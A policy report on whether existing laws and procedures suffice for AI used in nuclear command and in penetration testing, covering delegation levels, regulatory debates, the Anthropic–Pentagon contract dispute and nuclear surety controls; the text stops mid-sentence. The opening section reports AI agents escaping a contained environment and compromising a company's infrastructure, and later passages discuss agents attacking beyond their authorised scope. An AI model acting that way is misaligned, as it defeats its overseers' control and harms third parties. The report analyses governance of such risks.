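# Whether existing controls suffice for AI in nuclear command and penetration testing

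## The question and the two domains

Governments brought nuclear weapons and computer intrusion under tight control decades before AI agents existed, and people now disagree about whether AI used in either field needs separate rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software planned by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify missile threats. In July 2026, according to the legal research institute LawAI (2026), OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people hold that existing laws and procedures already govern both kinds of activity, while others answer that those controls rest on the assumption that a person decides at each step.

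An existing control is a law, procedure, technical lock or contract term that governs an activity whether or not anyone uses AI for it. An AI-specific rule is one that applies because a system is AI or acts autonomously. A middle position between the two camps would keep the existing controls and add AI provisions to them.

### Nuclear command and NC3

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, including the decision to use them. In the United States that authority belongs to the president, who exercises it through the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) apparatus. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls command and control the "ways" and NC3 the "means". The distinction matters because a promise about who holds the authority does not settle what happens inside NC3.

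Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the US nuclear command system, including infrared satellites, radars, airborne command posts, undersea cables and ordinary secure phone lines. The Pentagon divides their work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. Most people who worry about AI and nuclear weapons think of decision-making, which is only one of the five. The whole system has to meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: a presidential order must always get through, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

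In a crisis, nuclear command works roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in flight. Human operators interpret the sensor data and judge whether the threat is real. Leaders confer and decide, and any order goes through a launch procedure with its own safeguards. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so there is little time for judgement.

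Decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision but does not formally make it, comes in the middle of that sequence. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain that these systems merge sensor data, intelligence reports and live communications into one picture and help commanders weigh courses of action. The systems' output then informs target selection. The three expect AI to enter mainly through early warning and decision support, with targeting a secondary use.

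It is hard to tell from outside how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. Yet Saltini and colleagues had already cited testimony in which the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called AI "central" to modernising NC3. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way and the guardrails for it as missing. Shanahan's statement is probably true only if "directly" is read narrowly. Most NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, so an AI tool that the military adopts for ordinary surveillance can inform a nuclear decision even if no one chose to put AI into nuclear command.

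### Penetration testing

In a penetration test, a tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes the usual steps. The tester agrees on the limits with the client, collects information about the target, scans it for openings, and breaks in, often by chaining several weaknesses together. The tester then records what an intruder could do from there, such as copying data or moving to neighbouring machines, and writes a report recommending repairs.

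A criminal does most of what a penetration tester does, with the same tools. The difference is authorisation, the permission that makes the test lawful. Nexus SecOps' *Penetration Testing Methodology* warns that a tester without it breaks the main hacking statute of the United States or of Britain. The permission must come from the system's owner, who may not be the person who ordered the test.

Authorisation also has a scope, which is the set of systems, methods and times it covers. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, an industry guide, separates what the tester may attack from how they may attack it, and covers the latter in a document called the rules of engagement. This document typically sets testing hours and names the people to call if the test has to stop. Government offices also use such rules, and *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022),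 a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), includes a template for them.

Suppose a retailer hires a tester to attack its online shop, which passes payments to a server owned by another firm. A command that is legitimate against the shop can be a crime against the payment server, and the retailer cannot authorize it there because it does not own that server. Someone has to recognize where the authorization ends before running a command, and until recently that task always fell to a person.

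### AI agents and degrees of delegation

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. The working definition here is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. A legislature that wanted to regulate agents would need a more exact definition, because a program that calls one tool on command and a program that pursues an objective for hours can both be called agents.

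Delegation means letting an AI system make a choice that a person used to make, or letting it shape that choice so strongly that the person rarely departs from it. The definition includes the second case because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this tendency to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, all of which are likely during a missile warning.

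Delegation comes in degrees. The entries below are illustrations, not reports of systems in service.

| What the AI does | In nuclear command | In a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters data | Discards radar tracks that it classes as false alarms | Sorts scan results and hides those it rates harmless |
| Recommends | Proposes a response to a warning | Proposes which weakness to attack |
| Acts unless stopped | Raises the readiness of forces unless an officer objects | Attacks one machine after another while a tester watches |
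| Acts alone | Launches | Picks targets and breaks in with nobody watching |

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. This rules out the bottom two rows for that action but does not affect the top two, which is easy to miss because filtering looks like clerical work. Agahi gives the example of machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such a filter could spare operators many false alarms, and technical failures have caused several nuclear ones. But if operators never see the tracks it rejects, its filtering replaces their judgment about those tracks. Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know AI has shaped what they see.

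Engineers have graded automation like this for a long time. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operating the agent, collaborating with it, advising it, approving some of its actions, and only observing. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A simple agent that runs unsupervised in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action.

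If that is right, a rule can cap the degree of delegation without banning the technology, and nobody has to accept more autonomy just because models improve. But the scale has a gap, because it describes only the role that a designer gives the user. An approver who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day is at the same level as one who reads every request.

### Where a rule can attach

Rules about AI can apply at different levels, and much of the disagreement is about which level to choose. Dean Ball (2024), in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, distinguishes three. Model-level regulation oversees the most advanced AI models themselves. Use-level regulation governs particular applications of AI, such as those in classrooms, police departments, or insurance. Conduct-level regulation forbids or requires certain conduct whatever technology is involved, so the same laws against fraud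 and theft apply with or without AI.

People often confuse regulating the use of AI with regulating conduct. MultiState admits that it struggled with the distinction in *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, its guide to American state bills. Ball's example is the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical and safety purposes. A manager who reads an employee's face unaided does nothing unlawful, so the Act regulates a use of AI. A conduct-level law would have to forbid the inference to everyone or to no one. Ball prefers conduct-level law, partly because standards of conduct change more slowly than technology.

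A statute against entering a computer without authorisation and an order that nobody may launch a nuclear weapon without the president are both conduct-level controls. A ban on letting AI authorise a launch is use-level. Restricting the release of a model because it is unusually good at breaking into systems is model-level. Those who say existing controls suffice rely mostly on conduct-level law and, in the nuclear case, also on the locks and procedures that a military builds for itself. Those who say AI needs its own rules argue for use-level and model-level controls. The middle position usually means adding use-level provisions to a conduct-level regime, such as a clause on AI agents in a penetration tester's rules of engagement.

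A rule's wording does not always show which level it belongs to. Shanahan notes that France, Britain and the United States promised in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This technology-neutral commitment does not mention AI, but on its face it covers decision support, which a ban on AI launch authority alone would not. This supports the view that existing controls suffice, at least in how they are drafted.

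Ball's position has grown more complicated since 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a fourth point of attachment, the large companies that develop the most advanced systems. They object to model-level triggers on practical grounds. California's bill SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, could outperform many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the line. After Anthropic's model Mythos showed extraordinary hacking ability, Ball (2026) wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that low-probability catastrophic risks are a classic area where deliberate regulation is often necessary, but warned that an overreaction could do more damage than the neglect before it. The International Center for Law & Economics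 replied in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the harder question is where a risk attaches and whether the proposed fix targets that point.

The other side sees the risk in delegation. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that the more autonomous an agent is, the less effectively anyone can ascribe its actions to somebody else. Laws that regulate conduct must attribute it to a person. If Leicht is right, existing law has a weakness in the feature its supporters consider its greatest strength, which is that it applies regardless of the tool used.

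### Four tests for a control

This report uses the same four tests to compare controls as different as a launch code and a hacking statute. The tests are not a legal standard, and no agency issued them.

- Coverage: does the control apply? In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out software that filters radar data.
- Prevention: does it stop the harm, or only punish it? A network block that confines a testing tool to the agreed addresses stops a stray attack; a prosecution comes after one.
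- Enforcement: can anyone find a breach and act on it? A client can check a tester's logs against the scope, but a government can hardly inspect a rival's warning software.
- Durability: how easily can someone withdraw it? The Biden–Xi agreement is nonbinding, so a later president can drop it without repealing anything.

The prevention test uses a distinction that legal scholars already make. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski contrasts risk regulation such as the EU's AI Act, which tries to steer a technology as people develop and use it, with law that responds to harm afterwards, as in a damages claim.

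The tests can also give different results in practice, because weak law can coexist with strong prevention. Cortino and Murphy report that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop, yet each has strong reasons of its own to prevent an unauthorised launch. Whether such practice covers the upper rows of the delegation table is a separate question. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little unless agreements between states turn the principle into operational safeguards.

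### Why compare these two

Nuclear command and penetration testing both have a long history of control but differ in almost every other way. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. In each of them, the state is the only lawful operator and writes its own rules. Penetration testing is a commercial service with many sellers, and the state's role is mostly to legislate and prosecute. The nuclear domain therefore has few actors to oversee but no authority above them to do it. Courts have authority over penetration testers, but there are far more testers to oversee.

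The harms also differ. A mistaken launch is irreversible, so a control that only punishes after the fact is nearly worthless in nuclear command. A penetration test that strays out of scope may take down a server or expose some records, and the client can usually restore the server and report the exposure. That is the ordinary case, but the harm can be more widespread. Ball describes Mythos as a model that automates a large share of the work of finding software flaws, which once took elite specialists, and flaws in widely used software can expose a great many systems at once.

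These differences affect what evidence is available. Intrusions happen often enough to leave incident reports and court judgments. The evidence on nuclear command comes from past false alarms, exercises and wargames, and Shanahan cautions that no current simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Penetration testing can therefore show how AI agents treat limits that people have set for them, without causing more harm than society can absorb. How much of this applies to nuclear command depends on the type of failure. An agent that misinterprets its scope is in some ways like a warning system that misinterprets a radar track, but a shortage of prosecutors has no nuclear equivalent.

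## The case that existing law is enough

People who think AI needs no separate rules in nuclear command or penetration testing usually rely on a general argument about law and new technology. Its best-known supporters developed it with fraud, consumer protection and start-up companies in mind, so it needs some adapting before it applies to warheads. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Existing law or procedure already forbids or controls the harmful act.
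2. It does so whatever tool someone uses to commit the act.
3. A second rule, written for AI, adds costs and forces legislators to define AI.
4. Anyone who proposes such a rule should therefore first show a gap in the existing ones.

Hacking is a crime whether the intruder types the commands or has a program do it, and the president's launch authority stays the same whatever software the command post runs. On this view, people who want new controls must show that they are needed.

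### Who makes the argument

In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation in January 2026, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues at length that the necessary law already exists. He means compensation for harm, freedom of contract, due process and criminal penalties, all of them much older than the technologies they now govern. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." Hardly anyone doubts that existing law forbids unauthorised intrusions and unauthorised launches. It is less clear that those are the acts people fear from AI. For example, a president who orders a launch because faulty software presented a false alarm as an attack has broken no rule about who may give the order.

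People who argue that the tool makes no difference usually use an analogy. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. If someone injures a person with a hammer, Perault argues, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature writes a separate code for how to make hammers. Perault works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology companies and stands to gain from lighter rules on AI development. This is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a fund that starts AI companies, compared AI to an electric motor when opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. Ng argued that a motor is a technology that becomes an application only when someone builds it into a blender or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate the application.

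Ng's version of the argument supports less than it seems to, because a ban on letting AI authorise a nuclear launch is a rule about an application. Someone could accept everything Ng says about motors and still want that ban. Perault's title, which recommends regulating "AI use", also leaves room for such a ban, although the hammer example is about conduct. Only the version about conduct, which Ball and Dickinson defend, implies that AI needs no rules of its own.

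Dickinson describes three problems with AI-specific rules. Large companies have more reason than the general public to lobby over technical rules, and they tend to get rules that suit them. Legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good rules, a point Dickinson takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Agencies find revising rules so slow and legally risky that they leave old ones in place or turn to informal guidance, which is less accountable. As an example of the burden on small firms, Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

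A definition can also cover far more than its drafters intended. Any user of OpenAI's GPT-4o could point a phone at a colleague and ask what mood they were in. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball asks whether the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work therefore made ChatGPT as a whole illegal in European workplaces.

Ball's essay also quotes two people who think rules on uses would be more burdensome than rules on the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that rules based on use or risk often end up much broader than rules aimed at a technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said this is because a regulator of uses has to check what everybody does, whereas developers can handle a rule about models themselves. Ball replied that both had confused regulating uses with regulating conduct. That answers the objection that everyone would face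 paperwork, but it does not show that a narrow AI rule must be expensive.

The argument about the burden of new rules is stronger for penetration testing than for nuclear command. A new compliance regime would burden small security firms that use AI agents much as Mississippi's burdened Bluesky. Nuclear command has no start-ups to protect, and a rule against AI launch authority would burden only governments, most of which say they don't want to delegate that decision. The main drawback there is slow revision, since a detailed technical standard for warning software could be out of date within a year and remain in force for twenty.

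The final step in the argument is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that policy driven by hypothetical worst cases discourages innovation. Perault would accept a new law only if there is evidence of the risk it addresses and its benefits exceed its costs, including costs to competition. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z and an investor with the same stake, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should first work out how AI's risks differ from those of existing tools such as search engines.

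Casado's question is useful for nuclear command. Computers have processed early-warning data for decades, so anyone who wants AI-specific rules there has to explain what risk a learned filter adds beyond that of a conventional one.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had much the same debate about the internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace law that the subject made as little sense as "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, racing, insurance and kicks. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting those cases would teach students very little, because the principles come from contract, property and tort. Someone who understood those fields could handle a case about a horse or a computer network. He added that lawmakers understood the new technology poorly and would probably write bad rules for it.

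Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that cyberspace did have something general to teach. He argued that law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture all constrain behaviour. Architecture is the way the physical world or a piece of software makes some acts easy and others hard. A rule against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. Online sellers in 1999 could not. The wording of the rule was the same online, but it relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to write down.

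Lessig's reply is the more useful of the two for AI. A technology-neutral rule still applies after the technology changes, but its effectiveness can depend on background conditions, such as a tester noticing that an address belongs to another company or an officer finding a warning implausible. If those conditions disappear, the rule prevents less harm. Whether AI agents remove them is an empirical question, and Easterbrook's side can fairly ask for evidence.

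Dickinson's history supports Easterbrook's view. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it, and Dickinson finds the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in responses to novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. Nearly all of these are media, and people feared they would damage morals or opinion. Societies could observe those effects for years before deciding that they had overreacted.

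Both bodies of law that supposedly make AI-specific rules unnecessary began as special rules for a new technology. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, and placed fissile material under government ownership. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986 and concerns only computers. A supporter of relying on existing law can answer that lawmakers had shown a gap in each case, since the older law of theft and trespass fitted computer intrusion badly. That is a good answer, but anyone who gives it accepts that general law is sometimes inadequate.

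### Adding nothing and filling gaps

Most of these writers would add something to existing law. Dickinson comes closest to adding nothing, describing the article as "a defense of doing less" and proposing no new statute, but still accepts that the law should sometimes change if the changes are "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson would leave most of the adapting to courts. One model Dickinson cites is the legal scholar Orin Kerr's 2016 proposal that judges interpret the trespass-like parts of the hacking statute by looking to social norms about access. But norms take time to form, and there is no settled view yet of what an AI agent may do on someone else's server.

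Perault would leave the law unchanged but spend more on enforcement. Prosecutors may need technical training to build cases about the misuse of AI, and agencies may need to share information about how AI could be involved in a violation. Perault thus concedes that existing law may not work with current enforcement resources.

Ball would also update the law where it "does not anticipate certain new crimes enabled by AI". In the same essay, Ball accepted the AI-specific reporting requirements that President Biden's executive order had placed on developers of the largest models. So even in 2024, the most prominent advocate of conduct-level law did not think it was enough in every case.

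Technology-neutral rules could do a lot to fill the gaps in these two domains. A legislature could make anyone who starts an automated process responsible for carelessly letting it enter other people's systems, whether the process is an AI agent or a simple script. A military could require an independent test of any software that can remove a track from a warning display. Both rules would constrain AI without mentioning it. The disagreement with people who want AI-specific rules is then partly about drafting and partly about whether AI fails in ways that a general test would miss.

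### Objections and replies

Perault's model is to hold perpetrators accountable for what they did with AI. But prosecution cannot undo a nuclear launch, and the model assumes that someone survives to prosecute. Supporters can reply that nuclear command has always relied on locks and procedures to prevent a launch, not on prosecution. In penetration testing, the threat of punishment does deter professionals who have a business to lose. The reply is right about nuclear controls, but a similar objection applies to the demand for proof that existing controls fall short. Waiting for evidence is sensible when the first failures are small enough to learn from. In nuclear command, the first unmistakable failure could be the catastrophe. Anyone claiming a gap still needs evidence, but near misses, exercises and laboratory experiments have to count as proof, because requiring an actual disaster would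 be asking too much.

A more basic problem with the hammer analogy is that a hammer does not choose what to hit. An AI agent testing an online shop may go on to attack the payment server by its own choice, which raises Leicht's doubt about attributing an agent's acts to a person. Supporters reply that the law has long dealt with harm done through employees, companies, animals and machines. Liability depends on who set the thing in motion and whether that person took reasonable care. This approach works well for compensation but less well for crimes that require intent, because an agent's owner may have intended nothing unlawful. Philosophers call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. Dickinson's "harm is still harm" is true for the victim but does not settle who the defendant is.

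Existing law may also be poor. A rule can apply to AI and still be vague, unenforced or easy to repeal. Perault's remedy, more money for prosecutors, does not help against a nuclear-armed state. Even within one country, "existing law" can mean a constitution, a statute that only Congress can change, or a department's policy that its head can rewrite quickly. These differences became the subject of a public fight in 2026, after the US military wrote the idea that existing law is enough into its AI contracts.

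### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had a special usage policy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". By January 2026 the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

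The clause applies to procurement the argument that existing law is enough. The military may not use AI to do anything the law forbids it to do, and the supplier adds no limits of its own. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic disputed that existing law was adequate for surveillance, telling the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons, which holds whether or not the law is adequate, was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave.

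The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and warned that a supplier might disable or alter a model during a military operation. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was the only outsider to file a brief for the Pentagon in the later appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.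 If so, the dispute was more about the principle than about any planned operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that, according to a defence official, Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States, and Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and work it out. Anthropic denied that Amodei said this and said that it had agreed to missile defence uses. Part of the Pentagon's account later appeared in Michael's court declaration of 24 March, which stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of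 its prohibitions. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. On the public evidence, the two sides discussed exceptions, but what anyone said about a missile remains disputed. In any case, the scenario concerned intercepting a missile, which is very different from deciding to launch one.

Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions named nuclear command. An AI system that launched a weapon by itself would presumably count as lethal autonomous warfare, but software that filtered warning data or recommended a response would not. Even the stricter of the two contracts on offer therefore left most delegation to AI in nuclear command unrestricted. The usage policy was also purely contractual, according to the court, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department was using the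 model, so it had to trust the department to comply.

### The designation and OpenAI's contract

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American warhead stockpile, was among the agencies that complied, and told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's AI. According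 to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights litigation, no other American company had received this designation by September 2026.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The published wording allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. For surveillance, it refers to the Fourth Amendment and existing intelligence law. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the accompanying technical safeguards were "safety theater".

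Anthropic's contract stated a prohibition itself, while OpenAI's pointed to one in a Pentagon directive and is only as strong as that text. The Pentagon can revise its own directives without asking Congress. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, which would make the contract more durable than the directive. That protection still depends on OpenAI's willingness to enforce it against a customer that had just blacklisted a competitor.

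The argument that existing law is enough implies that the state need not add AI-specific rules. It does not imply that suppliers may not add them, which is the Pentagon's policy. Freedom of contract, which Dickinson counts among the general tools that make new statutes unnecessary, supports letting suppliers add them. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Ball, who advocates conduct-level law, joined a brief on Anthropic's side. The libertarian Cato Institute joined another.

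### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026 the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Judge Rita Lin relied on undisputed evidence that a Claude model does not change once deployed, that Anthropic cannot reach it or switch it off, and that the department tests each new model before using it. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract.

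The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under that act by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, explains the difference. The 2018 act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no switch for turning Claude off by saying that the company shapes each new version in training and that the department cannot use old versions for ever. It also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect", quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), of over-constrained models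 shutting down during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring subversion and deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

Both lawsuits concern the government's penalties, so neither required the judges to decide whether existing law adequately limits autonomous weapons or surveillance. They are still evidence of how old law handles AI. Congress wrote both statutes with sabotaged equipment in mind, yet the 2018 act was general enough to apply to a chatbot's terms of use, much as Dickinson would predict. But the two courts reached opposite results on largely the same events, and in February nobody could have told Anthropic with confidence which reading would win. Judges can settle such questions case by case, as Dickinson wants, but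 Anthropic told Reuters that the designation had meanwhile cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier, preliminary order was also still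 open in October. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, and a supplier that insists on limits stricter than the law risks the same treatment.

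## How nuclear weapons are already controlled

The American military has its own controls on nuclear weapons, whatever AI suppliers put in their contracts. Most of these controls are decades older than language models. Some are rules about who may give an order, and others are physical or coded locks that work even against someone who ignores the rules.

### Always and never

These controls serve the "always/never" requirement from the first section. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The two conflict because a lock that keeps out a thief can also keep out a crew with a genuine order if the code fails to arrive. American rules therefore treat both outcomes as failures. The Department of Energy's order for the people who design and maintain the warheads, *Security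 and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorised use.

Much of the military's interest in AI comes from the "always" half. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to pick the fastest and safest route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. Neuman said a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. This would let AI choose the route but not decide whether to launch.

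### From warning to launch

Hays reconstructs the American launch sequence from public documents, using an imagined Russian first strike. It runs roughly like this:

1. Sensors detect a launch, and duty crews judge whether the signal is real. The warning has to rest on independent kinds of sensor, a requirement called dual phenomenology, because sunlight that fools an infrared satellite will not fool a radar.
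2. Officers confer. A first conference assesses the warning data, and a missile attack conference follows only if the evidence becomes firmer. Officers can stop at the first one, as they did in 1979 after a training tape caused a false alarm.
3. The president decides. Secure lines link the president to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. Advisers can object, but none of them has a veto.
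4. The president authenticates the order, using codes on a card known as the "biscuit". This stops an impostor.
5. The Pentagon's command centre sends the order. Its staff work with Strategic Command to turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that goes out by several radio and satellite routes at once. No single person has all the information needed to complete the procedure.
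6. Crews validate the message against sealed authenticators, which are codes that the military distributed beforehand. Two people must confirm it independently. A false message without the right code stops here.
7. Crews launch. Those in charge of land-based missiles use dual-key systems, so one person cannot fire alone, and most weapons also need an unlocking code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

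All of this may have to happen within the flight time of an intercontinental missile, or within a few minutes if the missile comes from a submarine. In other crises, Shanahan notes, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate.

After the president has decided, everyone further down the chain checks whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise or whether the warning behind it was true. A missile crew can confirm that the codes match, but it has no radar of its own to check the warning. If false information gets past the first two steps and persuades the president, the resulting order will pass the later checks and be carried out as reliably as any other.

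### Authority and the people in the chain

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the top-level instruction in this body of rules, names the president as the "sole authority" for using American nuclear weapons. Hays at one point describes the defence secretary as sharing that authority, but the instruction does not. As a partial exception, if the command posts on the ground no longer work during a war, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for delegating authority.

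The two-person rule applies far beyond launch. In a 2013 instruction, the Department of the Air Force told every unit that handles nuclear weapons or their critical components to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, so that nobody could carry out a wrong or unauthorised procedure alone. The department's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction and several related ones.

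Both members of the pair must have passed reliability screening. According to the entry on the governing rule, *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, in the online archive President and the Bomb, the screening covers people who work with weapons, with nuclear command systems and with the codes and devices that control them. The Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation after hiring. It also bars people with Sigma 14 access, which covers information about how someone might set off a weapon without authorisation, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. The ban separates knowledge of the weak points from access to the hardware.

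These controls were created to guard against disloyal, unstable or careless people, and they work well for that. They are less effective against a mistake that two reliable people share. If both members of a team read the same wrong display, for example, the second person adds little protection. Nobody screens the president for reliability in this way.

### Locks and surety standards

A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into a weapon or its delivery system, that keeps the weapon from arming without the right code. Hays says that modern details are secret, but that the highest levels of command are believed to hold the codes closely and send them with the authenticated order. The links are also designed to slow the process down to give people time for a last check, so they fit poorly with AI tools that the military wants mainly for their speed.

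The locks are one part of what the American government calls nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons taken together. The Department of Defense sets four surety standards, which require measures to prevent:

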